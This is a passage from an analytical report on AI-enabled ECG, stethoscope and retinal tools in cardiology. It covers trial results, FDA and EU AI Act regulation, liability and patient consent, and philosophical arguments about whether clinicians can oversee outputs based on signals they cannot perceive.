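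The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 of their patients in emergency departments and hospital wards. It randomised individual patients, so the same doctor could receive alerts about some and not others. The threshold for an alert was a score higher than 95% of those in an earlier reference population, and nearly 9% of the trial's patients exceeded it. Doctors received a message that an ECG indicated a high risk of mortality, with the instruction "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions," according to The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events*.

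| Deaths within 90 days | Doctors received alerts | No alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Flagged patients | 16.0% | 23.0% |
| Flagged patients, cardiac deaths only | 0.2% | 2.4% |

Among all patients, the death rate was 17% lower with alerts, a difference of 0.7 percentage points, or one fewer death per 140 patients or so. Among flagged patients, it was 31% lower, or one fewer death per 14 patients. These percentages imply about 45 fewer deaths among flagged patients and about nine fewer among everyone else. That is the pattern to expect if the alerts made the difference, because doctors received no warnings about the other patients.

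In *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, an abstract about the same trial, Lin, Lin and Liu reported that the alerted doctors gave flagged patients more intensive care, treated more arrhythmias, and ordered more echocardiograms and blood tests for electrolytes (salts such as potassium). The researchers acknowledge in the full paper that they don't yet know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths.

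Deaths among flagged patients fell by seven percentage points, and cardiac deaths account for only 2.2 of those. In the control group, flagged patients also died of cancer and sepsis more often than unflagged patients, so the model seems to flag people who are very ill for many reasons. Its score was correlated with heart rate and with an early-warning score that hospitals calculate from routine observations. The alert may therefore have worked mainly by making a doctor look again at a sick patient, and an alert based on ordinary observations might have done the same. A trial comparing the two alerts could settle this.

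The overall result is also fragile. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio reaches 0.99, so the data are compatible with almost no benefit. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found no other randomised trial in its review whose main result was fewer deaths. Thirteen of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside the Taiwanese military use the algorithm, which the National Defense Medical Center has licensed to the computer maker Quanta.

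### Fewer scans and more diagnoses

Several of the same researchers ran another trial, this time of a model for low ejection fraction. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, randomised 13,631 hospital inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. Within 30 days, 1.5% of patients in the alert group and 1.1% in the control group had a new diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 50% or less. The same doctors had patients in both groups. They found more cases among the flagged patients for whom they received an alert, even though they scanned fewer of them:

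| Flagged patients | No alerts | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 583 | 629 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 248 (43%) | 231 (37%) |
| Ejection fraction 50% or less | 50 | 79 |
| Ejection fraction 30% or less | 17 | 15 |

This is hard to explain, because the alert didn't tell doctors which of the flagged patients were true cases. Bollmann and colleagues attribute the better yield to cardiologists, whom doctors consulted for 29% of flagged patients with alerts and 24% without. But the yield also rose among patients who never saw a cardiologist, from 33 cases in 180 scans to 43 in 135. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alert prompted doctors to assess patients more carefully before ordering a scan. They examined the consultations only after seeing the results, so they consider this explanation a hypothesis to test.

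The extra diagnoses were mostly of moderate disease. Alerts did not increase the number of patients found to have an ejection fraction of 30% or less, who have the most to gain from treatment. The researchers originally registered the trial with a target of 84,000 patients and a different main outcome, an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days. They updated the registry in October 2024, more than a year after the last patients joined. They disclosed the change and gave their reasons, but the original outcome might not have shown a benefit.

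Death rates within 30 days were similar with alerts (4.3%) and without (4.5%), and the hazard ratio was 1.00. Doctors can therefore make more diagnoses without saving more lives in the short term. This result doesn't contradict that of Lin and colleagues, who used a different model and a longer follow-up.

### Pregnant and postpartum women in Nigeria

Heart failure is easy to miss in late pregnancy because its symptoms, such as breathlessness and swollen legs, are also common in healthy pregnant women. In *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population*, Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues (2024) randomised 1,232 women at six Nigerian hospitals and analysed results from 1,195 of them. Women in the screening group had a 12-lead ECG and a recording from a digital stethoscope, which picks up an ECG as well as heart sounds. AI models analysed both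 recordings. Women in the control group had an ECG and usual care.

Screening with the stethoscope found an ejection fraction below 50% in 24 of 587 women (4.1%), while usual care found it in 12 of 608 (2.0%). Doctors would have to screen 47 women to find one extra case. The FDA-cleared model for the 12-lead ECG found 20 cases, not significantly more than usual care.

Unlike in EAGLE, every woman in the screening group had an echocardiogram at the start, whatever the models' output, though the researchers counted a case only if the model had flagged it. Women in the control group had one only if a doctor ordered it, and some may have gone without because of the cost. The trial therefore shows how many more cases screening with a guaranteed scan finds than usual care does, but not how often doctors would act on a flag. At the first visit, the stethoscope flagged 122 women, of whom 22 had a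 weak heart, so a hospital using it would need to scan five or six flagged women for each case found.

More women died in the screening group, 12 compared with three. Chance alone would produce such a gap in about one trial in 40, but death was one of eight secondary outcomes and the researchers did not correct for testing so many. Seven of the 12 deaths had unknown causes or causes unrelated to the heart. Nigeria has no national death registry, and the researchers learned of most deaths by telephoning the women or their relatives. They suggest that families in the screening group knew the study staff better and were more willing to tell them of a death. This explanation is plausible but untested. Nobody has identified a way the screening could have caused the deaths. A larger trial would need to record deaths in the same way in both groups.

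Ahmed and colleagues combined this trial with EAGLE and the one by Tsai and colleagues, and found that screening increased new diagnoses by 36% (confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra case for every 204 people screened. They rate the certainty of this evidence as high in their text but low in their table. The lower rating is easier to defend, since doctors knew which patients the model had flagged and the trials measured somewhat different things.

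### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

Doctors in a British trial used a similar stethoscope on very few patients. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 general practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. Staff at 96 of the practices received the device and training. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a single-lead ECG, and three algorithms analyse the recordings for signs of weak pumping, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. Clinicians decided when to use it.

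Over the following year, practices with the device diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the other practices (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly either, as Hinze reported in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*.

This is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares all the practices by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the device. In a per-protocol analysis, the researchers also compared patients who were examined with the device to similar patients in the control practices. The rate among the examined patients was 2.33 times as high for heart failure, 3.45 times for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times for valve disease.

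The per-protocol figures can mislead because doctors chose whom to examine with the device. Suppose the device makes no difference, and doctors diagnose heart failure in 10% of breathless patients and 1% of others. If 80 of every 100 people they examine with it are breathless, about eight will receive the diagnosis. If the records used for matching don't mention breathlessness, and only 30 of every 100 matched patients have it, about four will receive the diagnosis, and the device would seem to have doubled the rate.

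Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician, points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the per-protocol comparison is no longer protected by randomisation. It also covered only about half of the patients examined, because the researchers could not link the rest to their records. Florian Klinglmueller, a commenter on the post, quotes the paper's statement that examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease. Matching can correct for such recorded differences, but not for anything a doctor noticed during the consultation and did not record.

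The intention-to-treat result has a different limitation, which is that practices used the device on fewer than 2% of their registered patients (12,725 examinations among 701,933 patients). At that level of use, even an excellent device could hardly have changed the overall rate. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the stethoscopes detect disease, though it is good evidence about the effect of handing them out in this way.

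The overall result still casts some doubt on the per-protocol figures. Suppose the examined patients would have accounted for 5% of new heart failure diagnoses without the device, which is possible because they were older and sicker than average. If the device had multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33, the overall rate would have risen by nearly 7%, well above the confidence interval's upper limit of 2%. If their share were 2%, the rise would have been about 2.7%, only just outside the interval, and the trial would be much weaker evidence against the 2.33 figure.

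Most of the publicity used the per-protocol figures. After a conference presentation in August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that patients examined with the stethoscope were twice as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis. Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), a press release from the stethoscope's maker, also leads with these figures. Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* does report that diagnoses did not increase overall, and attributes this mainly to inconsistent use.

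After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Mihir Kelshiker, who co-led the study, said the device added steps to routine care and didn't work well with existing record systems. False alarms may also have discouraged doctors. Blood tests or scans showed that about two-thirds of the people flagged for heart failure didn't have it. Euronews (2025) reported that the researchers advised using the device only for patients with suspected heart problems, not in routine health checks.

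An English trial of screening for atrial fibrillation had a similar result. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that, among people whom a machine learning model rated as high risk, doctors diagnosed an arrhythmia in 5.63% of the screening group and 4.93% of those receiving usual care, a difference that chance could explain. The rate was 9.41% among those in the screening group who took the diagnostic test.

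### What trials leave open

Ahmed and colleagues searched again in September 2026 and found no new trials of ECG screening for low ejection fraction, though two were under way. Mayo Clinic's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study Of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software* describes a randomised trial in outpatients. Its outcome will again be the number of diagnoses, this time of an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Rho and colleagues found no randomised trial of the retinal score Reti-CVD.

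Trials are poor at detecting rare harms. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. In EAGLE, the clinicians who saw the output had about 700 flagged patients. Even if none of them had suffered serious harm from a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about one in 230, which would affect many people in a national screening programme.

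A trial's result also depends on how doctors work where it was done. Alerts led to more scans of flagged patients in American clinics and fewer in a Taiwanese hospital, and in Britain most practices hardly used the device. Usual care matters too, because a model can add little where doctors already scan nearly everyone who needs it.

Software updates raise a similar problem. In the Nigerian data, the original Mayo model flagged seven of 17 women with an ejection fraction of 35% or less. The revised, FDA-cleared version rejected three of the 17 ECGs as too poor to read and flagged 12 of the other 14. A hospital can rerun an accuracy test after an update, but the test won't show whether doctors respond to the new version's flags as they did to the old one's.

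A trial also can't show whether a particular flag is right. An echocardiogram usually can if the flag is for weak pumping, but for the Taiwanese mortality alert, even the patient's outcome doesn't show whether the flag was right. Of every 100 flagged patients whose doctors received the alert, 84 were alive after 90 days. Judging by the control group, about 77 of them would have survived anyway and seven survived because of the alert, but nobody can identify those seven.

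## Regulation and the record of use in clinics

American and European law both call for a professional to supervise medical software, but neither requires the professional to be able to see what the software detected. In the United States, some programs are exempt from device rules if a doctor can review the basis of their advice. The European Union's AI Act will require makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, although medical devices will not have to comply until August 2028.

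### The American test for advice that a doctor can review

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The current guidance on this exemption, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), appeared on 29 January and replaced a version issued earlier that month. It is not binding, but it explains how the agency interprets the law. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these conditions:

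1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as ECG leads.
2. It works with medical information, such as a blood pressure reading, a radiologist's report or a clinical guideline.
3. It offers a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

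The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what information the software uses, how it works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in tests. In one of the guidance's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program doesn't meet the condition, partly because the doctor can't find out which variables most influenced the suggestion. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet it either, because the doctor has little time to review anything and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

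A network that detects weak pumping from an ECG fails the first condition because the guidance counts an ECG waveform as a pattern. Even software that measures heart rate from the waveform is a device for this reason, although anyone could check its result with a ruler. The rule for images and signals applies whether or not a doctor can perceive the finding. The network would probably fail the fourth condition too, since its makers can't say which features of the curve it used.

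The same rule treats a retinal score differently from an ordinary risk calculator. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood test results, unless the prediction is for the next 24 hours. If the maker added a retinal photograph to the inputs, the software would be a device.

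Some designs are harder to classify. The Japanese ECG models described earlier used 178 measurements that the machine had calculated, rather than the curve itself. The FDA treats a single test result as medical information but five successive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern. If a product built on such measurements met the first condition, its status might depend on the fourth, which would give its maker a reason to prefer a model that doctors can follow.

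Software that fails the test can still reach the market, but its maker must first go through the FDA's device procedures, where evidence about many patients replaces a doctor's own review.

### How one ECG tool obtained clearance

Anumana's algorithm for low ejection fraction, which Carter and colleagues tested, went through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The summary that the FDA released (2023) compares the algorithm with Viz HCM, software that looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy on the ECG. Cardiologists had labelled Viz HCM's training data by finding signs of the disease in the tracings, whereas Anumana's labels came from echocardiograms. The summary describes the two approaches as similar because both rely on established diagnostic methods. It does not mention that a cardiologist can check Viz HCM's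 findings by reading the ECG but cannot check Anumana's that way.

The tool is intended to help screen adults at risk of heart failure for an ejection fraction of 40% or less. These are adults such as people who have had a heart attack, people taking drugs that can damage the heart, and women who have recently given birth. This use is narrower than the general-population screening that the Mayo team proposed in 2019. The label also excludes monitoring patients and reading ECGs in which a pacemaker sets the rhythm.

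The developers used records from 93,722 Mayo Clinic patients who had an ECG and an echocardiogram within two weeks of each other. On the 30% of patients set aside for testing, sensitivity was 85.7% and specificity was 84.2%. At four outside health systems, Carter and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%, both above the 80% target that Anumana had set in advance. They compared the results with echocardiograms done up to 30 days after the ECG. A heart can recover or weaken in that time, so some of the apparent errors may come from the delay. Of the people with a negative result, 98.4% did not have a low ejection fraction.

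The summary reports no statistically significant differences by sex, race, hospital or type of ECG machine. The test behind that statement compares diagnostic odds ratios:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

This ratio is about 28 for the whole study. A group with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 92.3% would also have a ratio of 28, but the tool would miss 30% of that group's cases, compared with 15.5% in the whole study. The test can therefore fail to detect the gaps that a single threshold produces between groups. It also has little power in small groups. Asian patients made up 2.2% of the sample, and if weak pumping was as common among them as in the rest, the study included about 24 Asian patients with the condition.

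The tool missed more cases in younger patients and gave more false alarms in older ones. It had higher sensitivity and lower specificity in people who had already had heart failure or a heart attack.

For each ECG, the tool reports that it detected low ejection fraction, did not detect it, or could not process the tracing. It gives no probability and marks no region for the clinician to inspect. According to the label, a positive result "may suggest the need for further clinical evaluation", a negative result should not rule out further tests in someone at high risk, and clinicians should use the tool alongside their own judgment.

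That judgment can be useful even though it adds nothing to the reading of the signal. At the published accuracy, a flag multiplies the odds of weak pumping by 0.845 / 0.164, or about 5. If the doctor put the chance of weak pumping at 2% before the flag, it rises to about 10%. If the doctor put it at 20%, because the patient has swollen legs and had a heart attack last year, it rises to 56%.

The FDA cleared a second tool, from Tempus, in July 2025. Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-Low EF* lists a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 83%, again with a target of 80% for both. The tool's training data consisted of 930,689 ECGs, 97% of them from white patients.

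### Retinal tools and the calculator they imitate

Retinal products for cardiovascular risk have advanced further with European regulators than with American ones. In early 2024, Toku's CLAiR obtained the marks needed for sale in the European Union and Britain, according to OT's *Toku gains CE and UKCA marks for retinal image analysis technology* (2024). In the United States it has the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation, which gives a maker faster access to reviewers but does not permit sales. As of March 2026, Toku had not yet applied for permission to market it there, according to the American College of Cardiology's *With Help from AI, Eye Images Offer Window into Cardiovascular Risk* (2026), which describes the trial meant to support the application.

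That trial enrolled 874 people aged 40 to 75 at ten American clinics. CLAiR tested for a ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke of at least 7.5%, a level at which doctors often consider statins. Its sensitivity was 91.1% and its specificity 86.2%. Since 26% of participants met the threshold, about seven in ten positive results were correct.

The reference standard was the usual American risk calculator, which uses age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The trial didn't follow people to see who had a heart attack. As with the Google network, age and sex alone could explain much of the agreement with the calculator, and any danger that the photograph revealed but the calculator missed would have counted as a mistake. The design suits a product that tells people to get a proper risk assessment, which is how Michael McConnell, the study's lead author and Toku's chief health officer,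 described its purpose. It also makes a flag easy to verify, since a doctor can take the measurements and run the calculator. The trial can't show that the photograph adds anything for people who have already had that assessment.

### Which European devices the oversight rule will cover

The AI Act treats a medical device that contains AI as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Most such devices meet this condition, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for these products by a year, to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

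Devices on the market by August 2028 will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after that. Makers expect to update these products, so it will matter a great deal whether retraining a network on new patients counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes, which may affect tools sold to public hospitals.

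Medical devices may still be exempted from most of the AI Act. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating them mainly under the ordinary device rules, with only a limited role for the Act. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The TÜV association, whose members test and certify products in Germany, warned against such an exemption in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).

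### Article 14 applied to an unseen signal

The AI Act's duty of human oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Its first paragraph requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the second, oversight aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, record keeping, transparency and accuracy among those requirements.

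Under the third paragraph, the maker can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. For an ECG tool, the maker could build in a quality check that rejects bad tracings, or specify that every flagged patient gets an echocardiogram. The echocardiogram would probably catch more errors than asking a cardiologist to look at the ECG again.

The fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A clinician could do some of these things for a single patient:

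- **Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies (point a).** A doctor can learn the published error rates and the groups in which the tool does worse. But one wrong output looks just like a right one, so monitoring requires someone to compare many outputs with scans.
- **Remain aware of automation bias (point b).** Knowing about this bias doesn't tell a doctor which flags to doubt. In the EchoNext experiment, cardiologists who saw the model's score still did worse than the model alone, so excessive distrust can also cause errors.
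- **Interpret the output correctly (point c).** If this means knowing that about three in ten of Anumana's flags were correct in its validation study, a doctor can do it. If it means knowing what in the tracing caused the flag, nobody can yet. The clause mentions interpretation tools, but heat maps show at most where to look.
- **Disregard or override the output (point d).** Any doctor can decline to act on a flag. Good grounds for doing so have to come from outside the signal, such as a normal scan last week or a pacemaker.
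- **Interrupt the system or stop it (point e).** A hospital can switch the software off easily enough, but it first needs evidence that something has gone wrong.

The list therefore leaves a clinician able to understand, question and refuse a flag, but not to confirm it from the tracing. The wording requires the maker to enable oversight but doesn't require that confirmation, and a hospital that combines doctors' knowledge of the patient with follow-up scans and regular audits could plausibly meet the requirement.

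The fifth paragraph of Article 14 requires case-by-case confirmation for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, which they can do by comparing the face with a photograph. The Act imposes no such duty on medical devices, and two more cardiologists reading the same tracing could do little to confirm what an AI flagged on an ECG.

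### Monitoring after clearance

The FDA's second clearance of Anumana's tool, in July 2025, shows what formal oversight continues after a product goes on sale. Anumana wanted to extend the tool to two more models of ECG machine, and it submitted checks on the software and labelling but no new patient study. The company also changed the stated purpose from "screening" to "earlier detection", which it described as a minor change of wording. The official use is still to detect an ejection fraction that is already 40% or less, though the new phrase could suggest that the tool finds disease before an echocardiogram can.

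The FDA has also approved in advance a plan for changing the algorithm, so Anumana can release updates that follow the plan without applying each time. The company must test each new version on stored records from several centres, with at least 20% new data. Neither sensitivity nor specificity may fall, and one of them must improve, either in the estimate itself or in the lower limit of its confidence interval. The second option is a weak requirement. If the test set grew by 20% and sensitivity stayed at 84.5%, the larger sample alone would raise the lower limit by about 0.2 percentage points, and the new version would count as improved.

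The plan guards against an update that makes the tool worse, but not against an unchanged tool losing accuracy because a hospital buys new ECG machines or starts to see different patients. The summary has no figures from hospitals that use the product, so it doesn't show how many flagged patients had a scan, what those scans found or whether accuracy had changed since 2023. The best available figures on scan rates still come from trials such as EAGLE, in which clinicians received reminders and half of flagged patients were scanned. The rate in ordinary practice could be higher or lower.

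Makers must report serious harm from their devices to the FDA, but such reports are poorly suited to revealing this kind of error. When the tool misses a weak heart, the patient is diagnosed late, as many patients are without AI. To trace the delay to the tool, someone would have to find the old ECG, see that the output was negative and show that the heart was already weak then. A low number of reports would therefore be weak evidence that the tool rarely fails.

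Hospitals could look for a loss of accuracy themselves, though the easiest figure to track is not very sensitive. Suppose a hospital runs the tool on 1,000 ECGs a month from patients like those in the validation study, and sensitivity falls from 84.5% to 70%:

| Each month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 218 | 206 |
| Flagged patients with weak pumping | 67 | 55 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 27% |
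| Missed cases | 12 | 24 |

Missed cases double, but the share of correct flags falls by only four percentage points. If half of the flagged patients have a scan, chance alone will often move the monthly figure by that much. To measure missed cases directly, the hospital would have to scan a random sample of people with negative results. In a sample of 500, it would expect to find about eight weak hearts before the change and 15 after it. That many scans is a lot for one hospital, but several hospitals could share the work.

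### Liability for following or overriding a flag

Neither the FDA's documents nor Article 14 settles who is liable when a patient is harmed. Negligence generally depends on whether a doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have in the same position, and the label is likely to influence that judgment.

Suppose a doctor dismisses a flag without ordering a scan, and the patient is admitted with heart failure a month later. The flag is in the record, and an echocardiogram would have been painless. A recent normal scan would be a good defence. Arguing that the ECG looked normal would be a much weaker one, because the tool exists to find weak hearts that doctors miss on the ECG. If the doctor orders a scan and the flag proves false, the patient has lost little beyond time and money. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to scan everyone the tool flags, even when they have sensible doubts.

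Doctors face more legal risk if they treat the output as a diagnosis. Prescribing heart failure drugs based only on a flag would go against the label, and so would using a negative result to rule out disease in a breathless patient with a history of heart attacks. The label's warnings help the maker because they assign responsibility for many foreseeable errors to the clinician. A patient might still argue that the maker knew accuracy had fallen and did not disclose it, but would need monitoring data that hospitals may not have collected.

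It is harder to say what a careful doctor should do when no test can confirm the AI's output. Doctors who received the Taiwanese mortality alert were told to attend to the patient intensively. If the patient then died, a court could not point to an obvious test that the doctor had failed to order, and experts could disagree about how much attention was enough.

### What to tell patients

Someone who visits an optician for new glasses may not expect a warning about heart disease. CLAiR takes about 30 seconds to analyse a photograph, so staff can easily ask the patient before running it. The patient should know what the software estimates, who will see the result and that a positive output needs a proper risk assessment. If the trial's figures hold, about three in ten of those flagged would fall below the 7.5% threshold in that assessment. McConnell acknowledged that patients benefit only if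 there is a clear route from the eye clinic to a doctor who can treat them.

Consent is more complicated when software infers a trait without reporting it. A patient can decline a heart risk score, but can't have a chest X-ray that contains no information about race. A general notice seems more reasonable than asking permission for every trait a network might infer, which would produce a long form with little practical choice. The notice would say that scans can reveal characteristics such as age, sex and race, and that the hospital checks whether its software makes more errors for some groups.

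Patients have a stronger claim to be told when hospitals share images for research. Gichoya and colleagues' results imply that even after names and the column for race are deleted, a researcher could infer race from the X-rays, including for patients who chose not to state it. Yet auditors need recorded race to compare error rates between racial groups. The amended AI Act allows both makers and users of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A hospital could explain that purpose when it asks patients for their race, and let them decline to answer.

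## Arguments about what oversight can mean

Doctors usually oversee a machine's reading by comparing it with what they see for themselves. If they can't see what a model detects, it may seem that they can't oversee the model at all. The argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. To oversee an output, a person must be able to tell when it is wrong.
2. Clinicians cannot perceive the signal that the output depends on.
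3. Someone who cannot perceive the signal cannot tell when the output is wrong.
4. Clinicians therefore cannot oversee the output.

Gichoya and colleagues argue that if a model relied on race and made race-specific errors as a result, radiologists "would not be able to tell", and human oversight is therefore "of limited use". Radiologists don't usually have the patient's recorded race. A hospital could easily display it, but knowing one patient's race wouldn't show whether race had changed the model's score. They also recommend audits by race, sex and age, which people would have to carry out. Their argument therefore applies to a radiologist reading one X-ray at a time, not to every form of human oversight.

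### How the argument fares for different outputs

| Output | Can clinicians perceive it? | Can anyone check it for one patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pumping, from an ECG | In part | Yes, with an echocardiogram |
| Sex, from an eye photograph | In part, after training | Yes, from the record |
| Five-year risk of a heart attack, from an eye photograph | Only some signs, such as narrowed arteries | No, only across a group |
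| Pneumonia, from a chest X-ray, with a score that race may have affected | The pneumonia often, the effect of race no | The pneumonia yes, the effect of race no |

The argument fails for weak heart pumping and for sex, because people can find the AI's errors without perceiving the signal. They can order a scan to check the heart or look up the patient's sex in the record. Clinicians may also perceive part of a signal, but this helps little with oversight. When trained people were shown photographs of a man's eye and a woman's eye, they picked the man's in about 66 pairs out of 100. They would be poor judges of a network that is right in 97.

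Nobody can tell whether an AI's five-year risk estimate for a single patient was wrong, even after five years. The same is true of an ordinary risk calculator, although doctors can see everything that goes into it. Researchers still oversee calculators by comparing predicted with actual events in large groups and revising the formula if the two differ. Requiring an overseer to recognise each wrong output is therefore too strict, because knowing how often the outputs are wrong, and for whom, makes some oversight possible.

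The argument is strongest for race, but even there a radiologist who sees pneumonia that the model missed can correct the error without knowing whether race contributed to it. But a radiologist who reads one image at a time can't see that a model misses effusions more often in Black patients than in white patients, as one audited network did. Someone has to count errors by group to notice that. The problem is worse for an ECG model that misses weak hearts more often in one group, because a cardiologist may be unable to see the individual errors either.

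*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system, and judges it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance officers add a further layer by enforcing rules and contracts. The argument from imperception mostly concerns real-time oversight.

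Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight may sometimes be impossible, and that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. A hospital would create such an arrangement if it asked a cardiologist to approve every flag for weak pumping by rereading the ECG.

### Trusting a process that people have tested

Some philosophers argue that doctors can be justified in using a model's output without any insight into how the model produced it. They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this view to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. On their account, staff who use a program to calculate chemotherapy doses are justified in believing that a dose is right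 if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

They take over four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether a result is an artefact of the model.
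- **A history of use:** people know where similar programs have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge and approve the program and its results.

Several kinds of evidence give some support to ECG models that detect weak pumping of the heart. Carter and colleagues validated one such model in four health systems, other teams tested how much accuracy varied between populations, and the EAGLE trial recorded what happened when clinics used one. Cardiologists can also explain why a failing heart might alter the ECG. The case for acting on an estimate of one person's retinal age is much weaker, because there is no independent measurement of a retina's "real" age to check it against.

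Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can achieve what critics of opaque models want. If a second program produces a heat map of the network's reasoning, the doctor needs a reason to trust that program, which may be just as hard to inspect. This worry is realistic, because some heat maps barely changed when researchers randomised a network's weights.

The philosopher Alex London defends a similar position by comparing AI with the rest of medicine. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch quote his observation that doctors routinely make opaque decisions because medical knowledge of causes is so incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the chest muscles along with the breast, on the theory that taking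 more tissue would prevent the cancer's return. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well.

The comparison with aspirin has limits. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Bjerring and Busch add that even when nobody knows why a drug works, a doctor can tell a patient about the people in its trials and what happened to them. They doubt that this information is always available for a network. But it is available for the ECG tools that researchers have tested in public, including how many people the tools missed and how many they wrongly flagged.

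In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that high accuracy alone doesn't make an algorithm reliable. It also needs sound scientific practice behind it and scrutiny by a research community. Durán discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. Its AUC was 0.95, and its accuracy fell to 48% when they retrained it on random labels, so it had found a real pattern. Durán argues that this still gave nobody a reason to believe that a person was a criminal because of their face.

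An important difference between this network and the ECG models is their labels. An echocardiogram measures the heart itself, but a conviction depends on the police and the courts as well as on what someone did. Even high accuracy is weak evidence when it is measured against poor labels.

Reliability also doesn't determine what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of blood infection in a premature baby. Two doctors may both believe the algorithm and still act differently for the sake of safety. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving people "defeasible reasons" to use an output, meaning reasons that other information can outweigh. For example, a normal heart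 scan from last week would outweigh an algorithm's flag for weak pumping.

### This patient and this year

An AI system's average reliability is a poor guide to its reliability for a patient who differs from the people it was tested on. Hatherley (2025) notes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that researchers can measure reliability in the whole population, in a local community or among people with a particular disease, and that the results may differ, with no obvious reason to prefer one.

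The digital stethoscope that detects weak pumping has a specificity of 78% overall, 71% in people over 70 and 28% in people with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Suppose a 75-year-old has this fault, the doctor puts the chance of a weak heart at 10%, and sensitivity is 85% in every group. A flag then raises the chance to about 30% if the doctor uses the overall specificity, 25% using the figure for people over 70, or 12% using the figure for people with the conduction fault.

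The best reply is that the doctor should use the narrowest group with enough people to give a reliable figure, which here is the group with the conduction fault. Doctors face the same difficulty with every diagnostic test. For weak pumping, they can also order a scan, which measures this patient's heart and makes the choice of group much less important. No such scan exists for a five-year risk score, so the uncertainty about the individual remains.

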